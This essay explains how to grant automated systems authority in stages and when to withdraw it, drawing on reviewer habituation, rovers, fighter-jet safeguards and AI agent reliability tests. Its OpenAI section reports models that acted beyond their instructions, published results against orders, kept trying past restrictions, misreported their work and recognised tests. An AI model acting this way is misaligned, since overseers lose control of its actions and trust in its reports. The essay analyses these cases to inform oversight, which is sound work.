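Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study to find out how carefully people review requests. Each tester was shown one plainly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it, which in calibration testing counts as 86% over-reliance. The refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

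That decline looks much more like habit than learning. Later commands were no less dangerous than earlier ones, so reviewers who were learning where to look should have caught more of them over time. Users also seem to pay attention when a request gives them something to think about. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, though a plan is partly a matter of taste and a user may reject one just to improve it.

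The 13.6% may not apply directly to ordinary users. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own files were at risk. The results also supported a change that Anthropic wanted to make, and its automatic check did far better, blocking 89% of the same commands. But the company's data suggest that many real users aren't careful either. By its count, 62% had at some point turned permission checks off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer.

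Turning off approval requests can be reasonable, even if habit led to it. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user spends five seconds on each request, and she catches as few dangerous commands as the testers did. She would spend about ten hours approving requests for every dangerous command she stopped, and would miss about six others. She therefore loses little protection by turning the requests off. The agent would still need supervision, though, and she might do better to limit what it can do without her.

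Habit better explains how users respond to single permission requests. The broader shift among experienced users could reflect either habit or learning about the agent, because the published figures count approvals and interruptions without showing what the agent was about to do. Anthropic could help distinguish the two by grading a sample of those actions for risk. If users with 750 sessions stop a larger share of the harmful actions than new users do, and a smaller share of the harmless ones, they have learned something about the agent. Stopping harmful and harmless actions at the same rate would mean they have only become used to it.

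## How to grant authority in stages and when to withdraw it

An organisation can hand over a task in stages by giving the system some authority, watching how it performs, and then expanding that authority or withdrawing some of it. The main difficulty is deciding when to expand it and when to withdraw it.

### Four stages

A shipping company could introduce its collision-avoidance system in four stages. The criteria below are illustrative, and a company would have to set its own numbers for them.

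| Stage | Evidence needed to enter the next stage | What should send the system back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system proposes a turn and the officer steers | Its proposals are right often enough in each kind of traffic, and officers can tell which ones are wrong | Errors that nobody can explain, or officers who follow bad proposals |
| 2. The system turns the ship after she approves | It does exactly what she approved, and officers refuse bad proposals planted in a simulator | Any action she did not approve, or officers who approve the planted errors |
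| 3. The system acts alone in open water by day, while the officer or an independent safeguard can stop it | A long record without serious failures in the conditions the company wants to add, and a stop that works in unannounced tests | Any action outside its limits, a stop that fails, a false report of what it did, or too many ordinary errors |
| 4. The company widens the limits, for example to night or to fishing grounds | The same evidence again before each further step | A serious failure in the new conditions, which returns the system to its old limits |

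Proposals are the safest source of evidence, because a bad one does no harm unless somebody follows it. But when the officer steers differently, nobody finds out whether the proposed turn would have worked. The company has to replay those encounters in a simulator, or its record will consist mainly of easy cases in which she and the system agreed.

Once the system carries out manoeuvres that officers approve, the company learns how those manoeuvres turn out. To learn whether officers would stop a bad one, the company needs to plant errors, like the dangerous commands shown to Anthropic's testers.

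When the system acts without an officer's approval, the safeguard is the ability to stop it, so the company has to test the stop function as carefully as the steering. An officer has time to interrupt a slow turn in open water. When only seconds remain, the company needs the automatic response that Bainbridge called for, and that response should not depend on the parts it checks. If it uses the same radar as the steering software, it will also miss any ferry that the radar fails to detect.

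A system can be at different stages in different conditions. For example, it may steer alone in open water by day but only propose a course at night, while the officer steers. This lets the company collect evidence of how the system performs in the dark before giving it any authority in those conditions.

Some events should end the system's authority at once. If it turns the ship without approval, or reports a manoeuvre it never made, the officer can no longer rely on its limits or its reports. Ordinary errors are different, because the company accepted some when it released the system. If the company accepted one error in 100 encounters and reviews the record after every 200, it should expect two errors per review. If it withdrew the system at three errors, it would do so in about a third of reviews even if the error rate had not changed. If it waited for six, a system that still met the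 standard would lose its authority in fewer than 2% of reviews, and one whose error rate had risen to 4% would lose it in about 80%.

Withdrawing authority from the system should be easier than restoring it. The officer can switch the system off on a hunch. Before the company restores the system's authority, somebody should find the cause of the problem, fix it and test the repaired version.

### Rovers on Mars and in the Atacama

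Controllers on Earth cannot stop a Mars rover in time to prevent a mistake, because a radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to arrive and they usually send instructions about once a day. A rover that acts alone therefore needs safeguards on board.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed AEGIS, software that chooses rocks for a rover to examine. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis et al., 2017) describes its use on the Curiosity rover, where it aims a laser instrument that measures what rocks are made of. The software has two modes with different amounts of authority. In one, scientists choose the target and AEGIS corrects small errors in aim. In the other, it searches pictures from the navigation cameras, ranks the rocks by properties the scientists have specified, and measures the best match without waiting for instructions from Earth.

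Over 2.5 km of new terrain, AEGIS picked the kind of rock the scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with the roughly 24% they would have expected without intelligent targeting. That baseline matters as much as the 93%, because the alternative was often to point the instrument blindly or lose the time. A wrong choice also wastes only a measurement, so under the delegation rule AEGIS would have been worth using at a much lower accuracy. The 93% does not show whether the scientists asked for the right kind of rock.

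A driving mistake can end a mission, so controllers limit driving more tightly. They can mark areas the rover must not enter, and the rover stops by itself if it tilts too far or its motors work too hard. In April 2005 the Opportunity rover dug its wheels into a sand ripple while driving without checking its progress against pictures of the ground. Controllers needed more than five weeks to free it. Their limits had not covered wheel slip. Afterwards they let the rover keep driving, but had it pause to measure how far its wheels had slipped.

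Operators gave later rovers much wider limits. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma et al., 2023) reports that Perseverance's navigation software assessed 88% of the 17.7 km the rover drove in its first Martian year. Opportunity's software had assessed 2.4 km in 14 years. Perseverance once drove almost 700 metres without a person reviewing the route.

In its 2012 Seeker trials, the European Space Agency tested long autonomous drives in Chile's Atacama Desert, which looks much like Mars. The test rover had no satellite navigation and worked out its position from camera images. The goal was a 6 km journey, and the rover drove about 5 km in a single day. Engineers can walk up to a stuck rover in a desert, so they can give it authority there that they would not yet risk giving it on Mars.

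Desert tests only partly predict how a rover will perform on Mars, because no test site on Earth has Martian gravity. A successful day in the Atacama is better evidence that the image-reading software will work on Mars than that the wheels will grip Martian sand as predicted. A team could reasonably use this evidence to justify short autonomous drives on Mars, with slip checks, and then lengthen the drives.

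### A system that takes control without asking

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which takes over just before a crash, skips the approval stage because the pilot has no time to respond and may be unconscious. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map, and to recover, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard. The pilot can override it.

The US Air Force began fielding the system in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In May 2016, a student flying from Arizona blacked out in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived. His instructor radioed him to recover, but the system had to pull the aircraft out of the dive.

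Its designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding collisions third. Avoiding collisions came last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. Suppose a pilot on a low pass always begins to pull up at least two seconds before the last safe moment. A system that takes over three seconds before that moment would interrupt her on every pass. If it waits until half a second before, it will act only when she has failed to pull up. The designers accepted a smaller safety margin in return, because a system that acts so late has little room for an error in the map.

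According to the research Hobbs and colleagues summarise, a prominent reason pilots trusted the system was that it avoided such nuisance activations. Pilots also liked automation that behaved in familiar ways and matched their training and their own way of flying. A pilot would roll upright and pull up to escape the ground, so when the system does the same, she can recognise the manoeuvre at once and is less likely to fight it.

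Ho and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots in the system's early years of service for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. They judged that pilots generally trusted it appropriately. The pilots stayed somewhat sceptical, tended to blame faults on hardware, and gained trust from reports of colleagues it had saved. Ho and colleagues also found that the display cue showing when the system is close to acting could change how pilots flew. A pilot could, for instance, start using the cue to judge how low she can go.

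Joseph Lyons and colleagues (2017) surveyed 142 F-16 pilots and found that experienced and less experienced pilots reported similar trust, but the less experienced showed more potential for complacency. The survey relied on self-reports and did not measure how the pilots flew. Still, it suggests that the Air Force should watch whether pilots who have always flown with the system start to pull up later than their predecessors did. If they do, the Air Force should act even if the system has never failed, because pilots would be using it as a routine aid when it was designed as a last resort.

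Most pilots will never need the system to save them, so their trust depends heavily on tests and on what they hear from others. Testing before release therefore matters more than it would for a system that officers use on every watch.

### The X-62A flights

The X-62A is an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. Under the Air Combat Evolution programme, AI pilots flew it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programme built up from simulation to real flights, and from defensive to offensive manoeuvres. In September 2023 the AI flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour and as close as 2,000 feet. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI, but DARPA says they never had to during the dogfights.

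This is good evidence that the AI could fly aggressively near another aircraft without causing experienced pilots to take over. It also supports the decision to build up in steps, since the hardest manoeuvres came last.

The tests do not show that the safety pilots would have stopped a dangerous move in time, because they never had to. To find out, testers would have to introduce a fault at a safe altitude and distance and measure how quickly the pilots disengage the AI. The result also depends on how cautious the safety pilots were, since a nervous pilot might have taken over in a pass that a bolder one let continue. And a pilot whose only job is to watch the AI is more attentive than a commander who is also directing other aircraft.

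DARPA's statement covers only the dogfights. Even if all 21 flights had included a dogfight and gone well, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 13% per flight. The programme also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across those flights, so there was much less than 21 flights' worth of evidence for the AI that flew the last one.

### How much a clean record proves

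If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and it is even lower at higher failure rates. So 300 trials without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%, whether the trials test drivers taking over a car or the system itself. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

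| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 1% bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 300 clean trials, the true rate may be zero or it may be 0.9%, which would mean 180 failures a year for a fleet with 20,000 encounters. If one trial fails, the tester would need about 470 trials in total, with no other failures, to claim the same 1% bound.

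The calculation assumes that every trial tested the same system. If a company ran 100 trials on each of three versions, only 100 of them tested the version it wants to release, and the upper bound on that version's failure rate is 3%. Earlier trials still provide some evidence if the change was small, but how much is an engineering judgement. A version can also pass by luck if the company tests enough of them. If it tests 20 versions and each fails in 1% of trials, about one of them will pass.

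The 1% bound also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. Suppose 285 of the 300 encounters took place in open water and only 15 among fishing boats. The upper bound for encounters among fishing boats alone is 18%. If the ship moves to a route through fishing grounds, the 1% bound no longer applies, even if the software is unchanged.

Finally, the trials have to be independent. Three hundred approaches to the same ferry on the same calm afternoon may provide little more evidence than one. Whoever keeps the record must also count a failure each time a person steps in to prevent one. Otherwise a system that constantly needs human intervention could have a perfect record.

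Some failure rates are too low to confirm with any practical number of trials. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence, solely from a record with no catastrophic errors, would take about 3 billion hours, or some 3,400 years for a hundred aircraft flying day and night.

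Engineers therefore combine trials with design analysis and independent safeguards. If a system fails in at most 1% of cases and a safeguard misses at most 1% of those failures, at most one case in 10,000 leads to harm. A few hundred trials of each could support that figure, but only if the safeguard's misses are independent of the causes of the system's failures. If low sun blinds both the ship's system and its safeguard, the safeguard won't catch the failures that the sun causes.

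### Reliability profiles for AI agents

AI agents usually come with a single score, the share of test tasks they complete. Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, argue that this is too little to decide how much authority an agent should have. They propose 12 measures in four groups:

- *Consistency* is whether the agent gets the same result, takes a similar path and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
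- *Robustness* is whether it copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its good answers from its bad ones.
- *Safety* is how often it breaks set constraints and how severe the violations are.

Consistency is the clearest example of what an average success rate leaves out. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. The first always succeeds at eight kinds of task out of ten and always fails at the other two. The second succeeds 80% of the time at every kind. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on it, and average the results. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. An organisation can delegate eight kinds of task to the first agent and keep the other two. It can't divide the work this way with the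 second agent, which has only a 33% chance of succeeding at any given task five times in a row (0.8^5).

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One test had 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The other simulated customer service for an airline, with 26 tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

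Reliability improved only a little over those two years, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on the assistant tasks. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but rephrasing the request made many of them do worse. Newer models' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely, but it was not consistently better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of doing a task.

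Newer models also broke fewer rules, and most violations were mild. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare disaster. Their separate safety score can also hide one, because it multiplies how often violations occur by how severe they are. An agent with one severe violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with four minor ones. Anyone deciding how much authority to give an agent should look at frequency and severity separately.

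A clean result on the customer-service test would also be weaker evidence than it seems. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 trials, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 2% if the trials were independent. But runs of the same task have a lot in common. If each task's five runs counted as one trial, the bound would be 11%.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real work, and demand more of an agent that acts alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. They also suggest repeating the tests as databases and tools change. The advice is sound, but they do not say what the minimum scores should be, which would have to depend on how serious a failure would be.

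The profiles come from tests that used two sets of tasks and one way of connecting each model to its tools, and a language model judged the safety violations. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could improve the scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that an agent can be consistently wrong about what its user wants. An organisation should rerun the tests on its own tasks. Our clerk's employer, for example, could have the agent make the same 50 record updates five times each on a copy of the database before deciding which updates the agent may make alone.

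### Two decisions at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI withdrew authority from one model after its staff had begun to use it, and refused to release another.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that was built to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access, and the model then did things that tests before deployment had not revealed. In one case it published results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only on the company's internal messaging service. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and OpenAI paused access.

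Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and let users see more of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. The monitor addresses a weakness of approving one action at a time, which is that each step may look harmless even when the sequence leads to something the user would never have approved.

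OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low severity. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed.

Pausing was a good use of a limited release, since OpenAI found the problem while few people depended on the model. The evidence for restoring access is weaker. OpenAI did not publish the number of replays or the share of actions caught, and a safeguard that engineers build in response to certain incidents should do well on them. OpenAI's severity ratings may also be too lenient. One "low-severity" miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. A decision about authority should depend more on what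 the model attempted than on whether it succeeded.

A record without observed incidents is also only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

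The second decision came in September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October release. The model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also sometimes misreported what it had and had not done. These faults are especially serious together because a supervisor who relies on the model's own account may not learn that it has overstepped.

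GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", where it gives up when it meets an obstacle (interview in Mint, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*). If that is right, a version that gets more done may need tighter limits than the one it replaces, and an organisation should not automatically give it the same authority.

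OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company described it as its most capable model for complex professional work. The company's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the previous released version. The two performed similarly on most tests of whether a model does what people want. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, so at least part of the reporting problem remained. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This makes a clean test record weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently when it believes the work is real.

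OpenAI's guidance for developers resembles the third stage. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the guidance suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them, and keep working. The model should ask when the task's scope changes substantially, and check in before doing anything destructive or irreversible. These instructions are sensible, but they limit the model only if it follows them. If the clerk's employer doesn't want an agent to delete customer records, it should also deny the agent permission to delete them.
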